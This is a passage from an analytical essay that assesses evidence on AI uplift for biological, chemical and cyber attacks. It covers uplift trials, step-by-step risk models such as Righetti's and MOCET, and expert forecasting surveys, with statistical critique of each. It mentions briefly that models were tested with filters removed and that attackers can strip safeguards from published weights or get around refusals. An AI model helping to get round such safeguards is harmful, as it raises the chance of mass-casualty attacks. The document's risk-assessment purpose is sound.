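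Requiring an improvement of a tenth of the scale helps to exclude trivial differences, but it can also exclude changes that matter for rare events. In one set of ratings, the AI-assisted biological plans had an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. If the chance without AI had been 0.9%, the model would have nearly tripled it, which matters when estimating a rate, but the rise of 1.7 percentage points would have fallen short of the required ten.

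Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, in which ten novices used the company's Beam model to plan how to reconstruct a virus and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. Most people in both groups scored zero, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores are consistent with that conclusion, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models only with each other.

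### From the screen to the laboratory

AI seems to help novices most with work they can finish at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, so the published ratio probably comes from a statistical model.) Calculating a rate requires the ratio, but the gain of 12 percentage points better shows how far the novices still were from competence.

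*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Its evidence on laboratory work includes a trial by the non-profit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

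Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because that range is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, it would be a mistake to report that the trial found AI doesn't help. The researchers had designed the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and most forecasters had also expected more people to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

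The partial results were more favourable to AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059). In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

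If we put 1.42 into the formula for extra attacks, 30% of successes by people with AI are extra, or three or four out of twelve. At the top of the credible interval, about seven of the twelve would be extra, and at the bottom, there would have been about four more successes without AI.

AI can reduce success by giving bad advice, and it often did so in this trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from the non-profit SecureBio and from RAND, reanalysed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, assembling DNA. It found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, whereas the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%,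 not the 21% that had made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had used the right materials and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices in 2025 were probably more capable than the others. Still, a trial with current models could well find much more uplift, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about attackers who use AI now.

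A trial this long is likely to be out of date by the time it ends. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, one of the trial's co-authors says that AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. The co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year. He or she puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million and argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

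### From a success ratio to a rate

None of these trials studied knives, guns, vehicles or ordinary explosives, which attackers used in the best-documented AI-involved attacks since 2025. The trials therefore provide no relative risk for ICCT's twelve plots. Even for the weapons they did study, turning uplift into a rate requires assuming that intent and defences stay the same, that the tested step is the bottleneck, and that volunteers resemble attackers.

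Fixed intent means AI changes how many attempts succeed but not how many people try. One reason to expect this, which Steph Batalis of Georgetown University gave in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that people with the skills to make a biological weapon don't necessarily want to use one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks there may be so many malicious people without such skills that one of them would eventually kill millions if it were easy. On the other hand, someone who gave up a planned shooting to work on a biological weapon because of AI, and then failed, would kill fewer people.

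How much a given improvement matters also depends on which step usually stops attackers. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, but released it so ineffectively that far fewer people died than might have. If people already complete a step nine times out of ten, even perfect help with it can raise the overall success rate by only a ninth. If they have no way to get the materials, better laboratory skills won't help them. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, so its trial could not test whether AI helps with getting either. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the barrier.

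The volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that could make the estimates too high or too low. Most of the volunteers in Active Site's trial were undergraduates, who earned an hourly wage and could work only during supervised sessions. An attacker could spend years on a project, recruit someone with training or choose an easier weapon, but would also have to work in secret. METR says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices, and a trial of novices reveals little about people who already have laboratory skills.

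Defences could change as well. The models in Active Site's trial had fewer safeguards than an attacker would normally face, and Amazon's safeguards brought its model back below the threshold for radiological weapons. Police can use chat logs as evidence, and companies can report suspicious users. A trial that gives volunteers unrestricted access does not measure these effects. But safeguards can also weaken, or attackers can switch to a model without any.

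Forecasters who have tried to convert uplift into risk do not treat the two as proportional. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked superforecasters and biology experts to imagine that a repeat of Active Site's trial had found a fivefold uplift. The group's median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a factor of about 2.3. This would make sense if they thought novices accounted for about a third of the risk and that this third would grow fivefold. The forecast also included laboratory accidents, which should depend much less on how much AI helps attackers.

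The assumption about intent can matter more than the measured uplift. Suppose one kind of attack would succeed once every 20 years without AI, every attacker now uses AI, and all four assumptions hold. At Active Site's combined estimate of 1.42, AI would add one attack about every 48 years. At the top of the credible interval, it would add one every 12 years, and at the bottom there would be slightly fewer attacks than without AI. But if AI also doubled the number of people who tried, the same estimate of 1.42 would imply a total of one attack every seven years. None of these trials could have detected that doubling.

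## Models that multiply the steps to an attack

A trial can measure how much AI helps with one stage of an attack. The rate of attacks also depends on how many people try, whether they get past the other stages, and how much harm follows. Step-by-step risk models estimate each factor separately and multiply the estimates, as engineers have done for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. This gives an estimate even for an event that has never happened, when counting past cases gives only an upper bound. But an error in any factor throws the result off by the same proportion, and some of the factors are little better than guesses.

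Righetti's model, the source of the estimate of 0.15% a year for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, is perhaps the most detailed public model of this kind. It covers only epidemics that are started deliberately by an individual or a group of up to five people and kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It excludes larger groups, governments and agents that don't spread from person to person.

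### Six factors

The first factor is the number of people who have a given level of education and could afford the equipment. The second is laboratory success, the chance that someone who tried could make a known virus in a working laboratory without interference. This depends heavily on persistence. Righetti assumes that only about a third of those who tried for a month would continue for three, and about 8% for a year. In a survey used for the model, the median respondent put a science graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Most of the successes therefore come from the few who keep going, and AI would make a large difference only if it helped people who now give up early.

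The third factor, operational success, is the chance that someone who could do the laboratory work would also get the materials, avoid the police and carry out a release. The fourth, intent, is the yearly number of attempts per million people, estimated from the comparisons with other rare crimes and past plots. The fifth is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and the sixth is the number of deaths if it does.

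The table shows the first four factors for the three groups in the model. (The published summary labels the third factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the percentages are success rates.)

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Capable people | Attempts per million per year | Successful releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 |
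| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The last column is the number of capable people multiplied by the intent rate, and it adds up to 0.0101, or about 1% a year. Biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the table but account for about two-thirds of the releases. Righetti estimates that a release has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which lowers the rate to 0.2% a year, or one epidemic every 500 years.

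### Why the published figures are lower

The published estimate is 0.15% a year, with a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. It is the median result of 100,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a value for each factor from its plausible range and multiplies the values together.

The calculation from the table gives a higher result because the counts of capable people seem to be averages, not medians. For example, the interval for capable graduates is 4,000 to 310,000, which has a geometric mean of about 35,000, but a few very high draws pull the average up to about 100,000. The three counts in the table add up to 171,000, whereas the simulation's median for all capable people is 89,000. Righetti also gives the combined rate of releases as 1% a year, but this is probably rounded up from about 0.75%, since 20% of 0.75% is 0.15%.

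The estimate of deaths differs from the simple product for the same reason. If an epidemic occurs, the central estimate is 2.5 million deaths (100,000 to 10 million). Multiplying that by 0.2% gives 5,000 deaths a year, and multiplying it by 0.15% gives 3,750. The published figure is 2,000 (146 to 35,000). The 2.5 million is close to the average for its interval, but the median is about a million, and 0.15% of a million is 1,500, which is closer to the published figure.

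Righetti's figure of 2,000 "expected deaths" is the median of the simulated values of expected deaths. If those values are roughly log-normal, the published interval implies a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year. Someone comparing this risk with others would need to know whether they were using the median or the mean.

The figure for deaths is also sensitive to the largest epidemics. Most of the natural-epidemic studies and survey forecasts that Righetti compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. When Righetti excluded epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the range fell to 0.4–1.1 million.

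### What AI changes in the model

In the main AI scenario, the chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% a year (0.15% to 12.75%) and the median for deaths rises to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The scenario assumes two findings about some future AI system. In one randomised trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a full virus-reconstruction procedure within three months. In another, such graduates use AI to write attack plans that judges appointed by the US national security community score at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in 2023.

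The estimate also assumes no safeguards, because Righetti wanted to show what safeguards would be worth. Active Site's trial with models from mid-2025 did not find the gain in laboratory success that the estimate requires, though later models may do better.

Even if both trials gave these results, much of the increase would come from other assumptions. The next table starts from the central percentages and adds the scenario's changes one at a time. The table's baseline is 0.16% instead of 0.15% because the summary version of the model rounds laboratory success for "everyone else" up to 0.1%.

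| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Intent doubles among graduates and everyone else | 1.13% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the last line, where Righetti assumes that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. The better attack plans don't appear in the table because Righetti leaves operational success unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the newly capable people.

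A second scenario adds AI that can help find more dangerous viruses. The chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3% a year, but estimated deaths rise to 52,000 because each epidemic would be worse.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year for the baseline and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) for the main AI scenario, with 8,000 deaths instead of 14,000. The median for the experts alone rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, so they expected AI to triple the risk, while Righetti expected it to rise sevenfold. Much of the difference comes from the number of capable people, which rises from 75,000 to 350,000 in the experts' estimates and from 89,000 to 981,000 in Righetti's.

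The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which weakens the support that the similar baselines provide. Even after reading the same draft, some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same factor that did not overlap.

### Intent is the weakest factor

Righetti attributes the wide range of the results mainly to uncertainty about intent among biologists and about the size of the worst epidemics. The intervals for the separate factors support this. For biologists, the top of the interval is 100 times the bottom for intent, 10 times for both the number of people and laboratory success, 4 times for the chance of spread and 2.5 times for operational success. If the errors are independent and the ranges log-normal, intent contributes about 60% of the variance, on a logarithmic scale, in the rate of epidemics started by biologists. For graduates, intent contributes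 about half and laboratory success about a third. In the estimate of deaths, the size of the epidemic is as uncertain as intent.

Better trials could narrow the range for laboratory success, but most of the uncertainty would remain. Intent also affects how much difference AI makes. Righetti's appendix gives graduates an intent rate thirty times lower than the main text does. If the rates for both graduates and "everyone else" were thirty times lower, the baseline would fall only from 0.16% to 0.12%, because biologists account for most of it. The AI scenario would fall from 1.13% to 0.26%, so AI would roughly double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven. A plausible baseline is therefore little evidence that the estimate of AI's effect is right.

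The factors also multiply one another's effects. When Righetti raised only graduates' rate of laboratory success, to 10%, the median number of deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only the rate of intent among them, to one per million, kept it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000.

### A model that borrows its number of attempts

Kim and Potluri (2025) used a much simpler design in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*. They asked an open model with weakened safeguards for help with chemical and biological weapons, and split its answers into steps. For each step, software found the most similar questions in a set of existing tests and used the results on those questions to estimate the chance that the step was right. Kim and Potluri multiplied these chances to get the probability that someone following the instructions would succeed, then multiplied that probability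 by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same agent.

For sarin, the probability of success was 0.82% and the average past attack had 2,315 casualties, which gives a score of about 19 casualties per attempt. The model multiplies this score by 30, the number of mass murders in its FBI data for 2017, to get 568.17 expected casualties a year.

The figure of 30 attempts a year has almost nothing to do with sarin. It assumes that everyone who committed a mass murder that year had tried to make a nerve agent instead. The estimate for anthrax uses the same 30 attempts, so adding the two totals would count each murderer twice. At 30 attempts a year and a 0.82% chance of success, a sarin attack would succeed about every four years, but Kim and Potluri's own table lists five major sarin events since 1975, or about one a decade. The casualty figure is also doubtful. Those five events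 killed at least 1,875 people, far more than died in Tokyo, so the average probably includes military attacks that no individual could copy.

The success probabilities are no more reliable. Two raters with doctorates gave the anthrax instructions a 16.5% chance of working, 14 times the software's 1.18%. For sarin they gave 0.5%, a little below the software's figure. Kim and Potluri call the method robust because a 10% deviation in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1%. That holds when some probabilities are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel. If every probability in a ten-step procedure were 10% too high, the product would be 2.6 times the correct value.

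They acknowledge that the score is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and assumes an attacker who can't check facts or ask follow-up questions. They defend it as a way to compare safeguards, since a model that gives worse instructions will get a lower score. The borrowed 30 cancels out of any such comparison, so it is a problem only when someone reads the yearly figure as a forecast.

### Cyberattacks, where there is a baseline

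Models of this kind work better for events that happen often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the general paper on method by SaferAI's researchers, covers nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success, and the damage from each success. The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who used little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change as AI scored higher on two hacking tests.

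In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems at the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase across all nine. For one kind of attack, nine human experts estimated AI's effect in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts, because recruiting people for every estimate would take too long. Compared with the humans, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, and were more confident.

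These models measure money, so they provide no rate for mass-casualty events. They do show that a better-founded estimate requires a record of attacks from before AI long enough to check the starting point. Even with that record, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers anyway so that experts could see exactly where they disagreed, which is difficult when a report only calls a risk "high" or "moderate".

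### Where the biological evidence runs out

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same approach to biological weapons while looking for a common minimum threshold for AI companies. They were able to propose a threshold for cyberattacks, based on whether a model ever completes a simulated 32-step break-in, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin for a quantitative one.

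Their reason applies to Righetti's model too. In cybersecurity, a wrong estimate of the number of attacks, the success rate or the damage will eventually conflict with data. For sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed any of the three, so the inputs are organised expert opinion that no existing record can correct. They also found no biological test that covered every stage, had been validated by outsiders, and left the best models much room to score higher. They describe a threshold that could be used once the missing studies exist. It would require good evidence that AI had raised the overall chance of success by an agreed amount, such as a doubling, and that the gain came at the stages that currently stop attackers. Gains in general knowledge, where models already score near the maximum, would not be enough.

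Righetti largely agrees with Anterola and colleagues about how poor the evidence is, but they need it for different purposes. A regulator's threshold has to survive a challenge from the company it restricts, while a rough estimate for deciding whether the problem deserves study can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful, provided readers know it could be that far off.

### Steps that depend on each other

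Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can give badly wrong answers. Suppose an attack has four steps, and in a population of 20 million, one person in ten can do each. If the abilities are unrelated, one person in 10,000 can do all four, or 2,000 people. If the same people can do every step, one in ten can do all four, or two million people. The true number is presumably somewhere between, but it can't be worked out from the one-in-ten figure alone.

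*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem among others. Some of its authors build such models. The report found that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, partly because AI's abilities tend to improve together. The number of pairs of factors that might be related also grows quickly, from ten in a model with five factors to 45 in a model with ten.

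The usual reply is that the calculation is exact if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Anterola and colleagues take this approach and estimate the probabilities separately for attackers with different levels of skill. But these conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, because somebody has to judge how likely people would be to succeed at the last stage if they had passed all the others, and no such people are available to study.

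Righetti responded to the same criticism from reviewers by raising the probability of operational success. The comparisons suggested about 20% for novices, but a novice who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually able, so Righetti raises the figure to 50% in the text. The table, however, uses 26%. Using 50% for both graduates and everyone else would give 0.2% a year for the baseline and nearly 2% for the AI scenario, so this adjustment changes the estimates by almost a factor of two.

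Errors in estimating different groups' rates can be related even where abilities are not. Righetti's interval for releases by biologists is 0.02% to 6% a year, a factor of 300. The interval for all three groups combined is 0.1% to 8%, a factor of only 80, although the other two groups' rates are at least as uncertain. This is presumably because the simulation draws each group's values separately, so a higher draw for one group usually offsets a very low draw for another. But someone who has misjudged how many biologists want to start an epidemic has probably misjudged the other groups in the same direction. If the three rates rose and fell together, the combined interval would be roughly 0.02% to 9%.

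The 20% chance of spread has a related problem. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that any known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it would then take off, and rounds the 16% product up to 20%. The first figure reflects uncertainty about whether any known virus is suitable, and the answer is the same for every attacker. Taken literally, these figures imply a 60% probability that the true chance of spread is near zero until somebody discovers a suitable virus, and a 40% probability that it is about 40%. The published interval of 10% to 40% leaves out the near-zero case, although by these figures it is the more likely one.

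### Routes left out

An attacker who fails at a step may be able to get past it another way. If there are three unrelated ways, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A model that includes only one of them would give the step a 20% chance of success and make the whole attack look less than half as likely as it is. Anterola and colleagues think this applies to at least two stages of a biological attack, and that simple multiplication therefore understates the risk.

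The estimate also omits whole scenarios, such as attacks by any group with more than five members, so Righetti suggests treating it as closer to a lower bound for biological risk from AI. It also leaves out any release that kills 60 people and then dies out, which California's law could count as a catastrophe. Participants in the workshop made a similar point about current models in general, and Jackson and colleagues warn that lower bounds are a poor basis for showing that a system is safe.

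However, calling the 0.15% a "lower bound" is accurate only if the estimates for the included routes are right. If Righetti's intent rates are ten times too high, 0.15% could be above the true total, even with all the missing routes counted.

The models also do not account for how attackers and defenders adapt. Jackson and colleagues note that a model could include these reactions, but each reaction would need more inputs that nobody has measured. The alternative is to replace the model often, but the workshop's participants doubted that the field had enough people or money to do that.

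### More steps are not more evidence

The number of steps in a model can change its answer, even though adding steps makes the model look more careful. One of Righetti's estimates of operational success assumes four tasks, each with a 30% chance of failure, which gives 0.7⁴, or a 24% chance of success. The 30% is a generic figure for people doing complicated and unfamiliar work. Dividing the same work into eight tasks with the same failure rate would have given 6%, although the work would be no harder. Righetti compared the estimate with other evidence, such as the success rates of past plots, rather than relying on it alone. MOCET has no such safeguard, so an AI model that writes the same instructions in more steps would get a lower score.

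Jackson and colleagues report that participants doubted whether detailed models were worth building with so little data, because the detail could give "a false sense of accuracy". A figure like 568.17 casualties a year is an obvious example, and the AI scenario's 12.75% is a milder one, since the inputs don't support its last two digits.

Where data are missing, modellers use a judgment or a number from somewhere else. Anterola and colleagues label most of their cyber inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. A newer substitute is to use language models as experts, an approach that divided the workshop's participants. The models cost little to use, but they may repeat what their training data contained, and their estimates of the danger from systems like themselves are not independent. Modellers generally defend putting a number on such inputs by arguing that people who refuse to write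 one down still rely on one when they decide what to do. That is a good argument for publishing the inputs, but it doesn't make the result more accurate.

### What could be checked

Models that multiply the steps to an attack can't be checked against records of past events the way flood models can, because the events that would confirm them are the ones people are trying to prevent, as Jackson and colleagues point out. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its assumption about laboratory success with the results of a trial. They also recommend building several models with different structures. If the models disagreed about the yearly harm but ranked the possible safeguards in the same order, a policymaker could still use the ranking.

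Someone could already check the number of attempts in Righetti's model. Its intent rates apply to everyone in each group, including the great majority who would fail. They imply about 0.05 attempts a year by biologists, 0.6 by graduates and 2 by everyone else, or roughly 80 in thirty years. The University of Maryland's database contains 13 individuals who pursued a biological agent other than a toxin over about that period, some of whom had no interest in a contagious one. As with graduates alone, either most attempts went unrecorded or the intent rates are too high.

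Security agencies may already have the files to settle this. If those files showed only about 16 serious attempts in thirty years, the rates for graduates and for everyone else would be about five times too high. Correcting them would lower the baseline estimate only slightly, to about 0.13% a year, but cut the estimate for the AI scenario from 1.1% to 0.4%.

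## What experts and forecasters estimate, and how good their record is

Some researchers ask knowledgeable people to estimate the probability of the event directly, instead of calculating it with a model. These people's answers can draw on experience that no formula includes, such as years of failed experiments, but fear or professional interest can also influence them. How much to trust the answers depends partly on how accurate similar people's past forecasts have been.

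### The 2025 epidemic survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. Respondents also estimated how this chance would change if AI had reached various abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments.

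| What the experts assumed | Chance in 2028 | Return period | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | 330 years | 3% |
| AI matches the best virologists on the test | 1.5% | 67 years | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years | 4% |

The last two columns assume that the chance stays the same every year, which the experts did not say. The superforecasters' results were similar. Some of the experts came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so they may have been more worried than the average biologist.

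The safeguards in the last row include keeping the weights of leading models private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who can download them can try to remove the model's own safeguards. Companies would also have to stop users from getting around refusals, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check customers and orders. Forecasters estimated that these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but that estimate doesn't come from testing the safeguards. Companies also can't take back weights they have already published.

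The 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI matching the best team of virologists, which OpenAI's o3 model did in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The median respondent had expected this to happen after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

The experts' current estimate isn't necessarily 1.5%, even though AI has met the condition. A person's overall estimate is an average of their estimates with and without the condition, weighted by how likely they think the condition is. To be consistent, someone who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the condition must have thought the condition at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. When they learned that AI had met the condition, they should have raised their overall estimate to 1.5%. But when the institute put a very similar question to a different group later in 2025,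 the median was again 0.3%.

The difference between the groups may explain some of this. Another possible reason is that people asked to imagine AI matching virologists on a test also imagined it having other abilities that usually go with that, such as teaching a novice to do the laboratory work. When AI did match virologists on the test, there was no clear evidence that it had those other abilities.

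### Who predicted the laboratory trial best

Parry and colleagues surveyed the later group, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, about the Active Site trial before its results came out. Most expected AI to help novices much more than it did. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

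Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Which group was more accurate also depends on what we want to predict. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The actual success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, so the virologists were closer on relative uplift, which is the quantity needed to estimate how many attacks AI adds.

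The same people disagreed far more about the risk of an outbreak. The question covered any outbreak in 2028, whether from a laboratory accident or an attack, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The last two figures correspond to one outbreak every 20,000 years and one every 100 years, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

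Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten of whom were superforecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of estimates also narrowed, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then and may have moved towards the group's average for that reason alone.

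Their view that a fivefold uplift would only about double the risk makes sense if novices account for about a third of it. The same explanation fits another of their answers, that the median risk would be 1.3% if a repeat of the trial found that half the participants succeeded instead of 5%. Multiplying a third of the 0.3% baseline by ten and leaving the rest unchanged gives 1.2%. The unchanged part would include accidents, government programmes and attackers who already have laboratory skills.

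They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, given the later finding that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants in the original trial.

### Forecasts for other sizes of event

Forecasts for smaller events are much higher. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). At a constant rate, these figures would mean one event about every 25, 20 and 57 years, respectively.

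Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. A constant rate would give almost the same date, so their answers do not suggest that they expect events to become much more frequent as more people use AI. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The forecast of one event every 25 years therefore covers more than AI-assisted terrorism.

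The strike on the school in Minab killed about 120 children less than three months before the survey began. Most panel members presumably didn't regard it as AI-driven, or took the question to be about later events. If it does count, the record since January 2025 contains one event in 23 months. That rate is about 13 times the median expert's estimate, but it is very uncertain because it is based on a single event.

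A larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants including 14 experts on biological risk, produced inconsistent forecasts for events of different sizes. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that these experts expected 3.4 uses of biological weapons with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and superforecasters expected two. For uses with more than 100,000 deaths, the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19 events, while the experts' medians were zero.

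Yet the experts also gave an 8% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) by 2050, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). An accidental release could explain part of the gap. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as release by an AI, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

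The choice of experts seems to matter at least as much as the wording. The 2022 experts' answers imply a 0.18% yearly chance, up to 2030, of an engineered pandemic that kills 80 million people. The 2025 experts gave 0.3% for any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The second death threshold is 800 times lower, so the estimate should be far higher, but it is less than twice the first. The organisers of the 2022 tournament recruited some of its experts for their interest in existential risk, and Williams warns that they may not represent the field.

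### The Lugar survey

Weapons experts have made similar forecasts before. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). In it, 85 specialists estimated the chance of a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological attack somewhere in the world within five years and within ten. A radiological attack spreads radioactive material, using ordinary explosives or some other method.

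The average estimate was 16.4% for a nuclear attack within five years, 29.2% for one within ten years, and 50% for an attack of any of the four kinds within five years, CBS News reported. The median for a nuclear attack within five years was only 10%, according to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005), so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. For a radiological attack affecting a major portion of a city, the average estimate was 27.1% within five years.

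No nuclear attack or radiological attack of that size took place in the five years, or has since. The outcome for chemical weapons is less clear. Insurgents in Iraq attacked with trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, and a sarin attack in Syria killed hundreds of people in 2013, within the ten-year period. To say that the 50% forecast failed, one would need a reason to exclude the chlorine attacks. The respondents were probably thinking of something worse, but we shouldn't resolve a forecast by guessing what people had in mind.

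Five years without an attack would be only weak evidence against a forecast that gave one a 50% chance, because an event with that chance fails to happen half the time. If one group had said 50% and another 5%, five years without an attack would favour the second group by only 1.9 to 1. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) drew a stronger conclusion, suggesting that because the world had avoided the worst cases for four years, 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

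Even two decades without either kind of attack are only weak evidence against the survey's estimates. If we turn the average answers into constant rates and extend them to December 2026, they imply a 48% chance of no nuclear attack and a 26% chance of no major radiological attack. If the two are independent, the chance of neither is 12%, which is too high to reject the estimates at the usual 5% level. The survey looks too pessimistic, but we can't tell from the record by how much.

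A more extreme forecast is easier to judge. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, and said it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that 20% a year implies a chance of nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower, or about 2% a year. Garwin's estimate covered only one year. If the chance had been 20% every year, the probability of reaching December 2026 without an explosion would have been about 1%. It would have been about 13% at 10% a year, and 67% at 2%.

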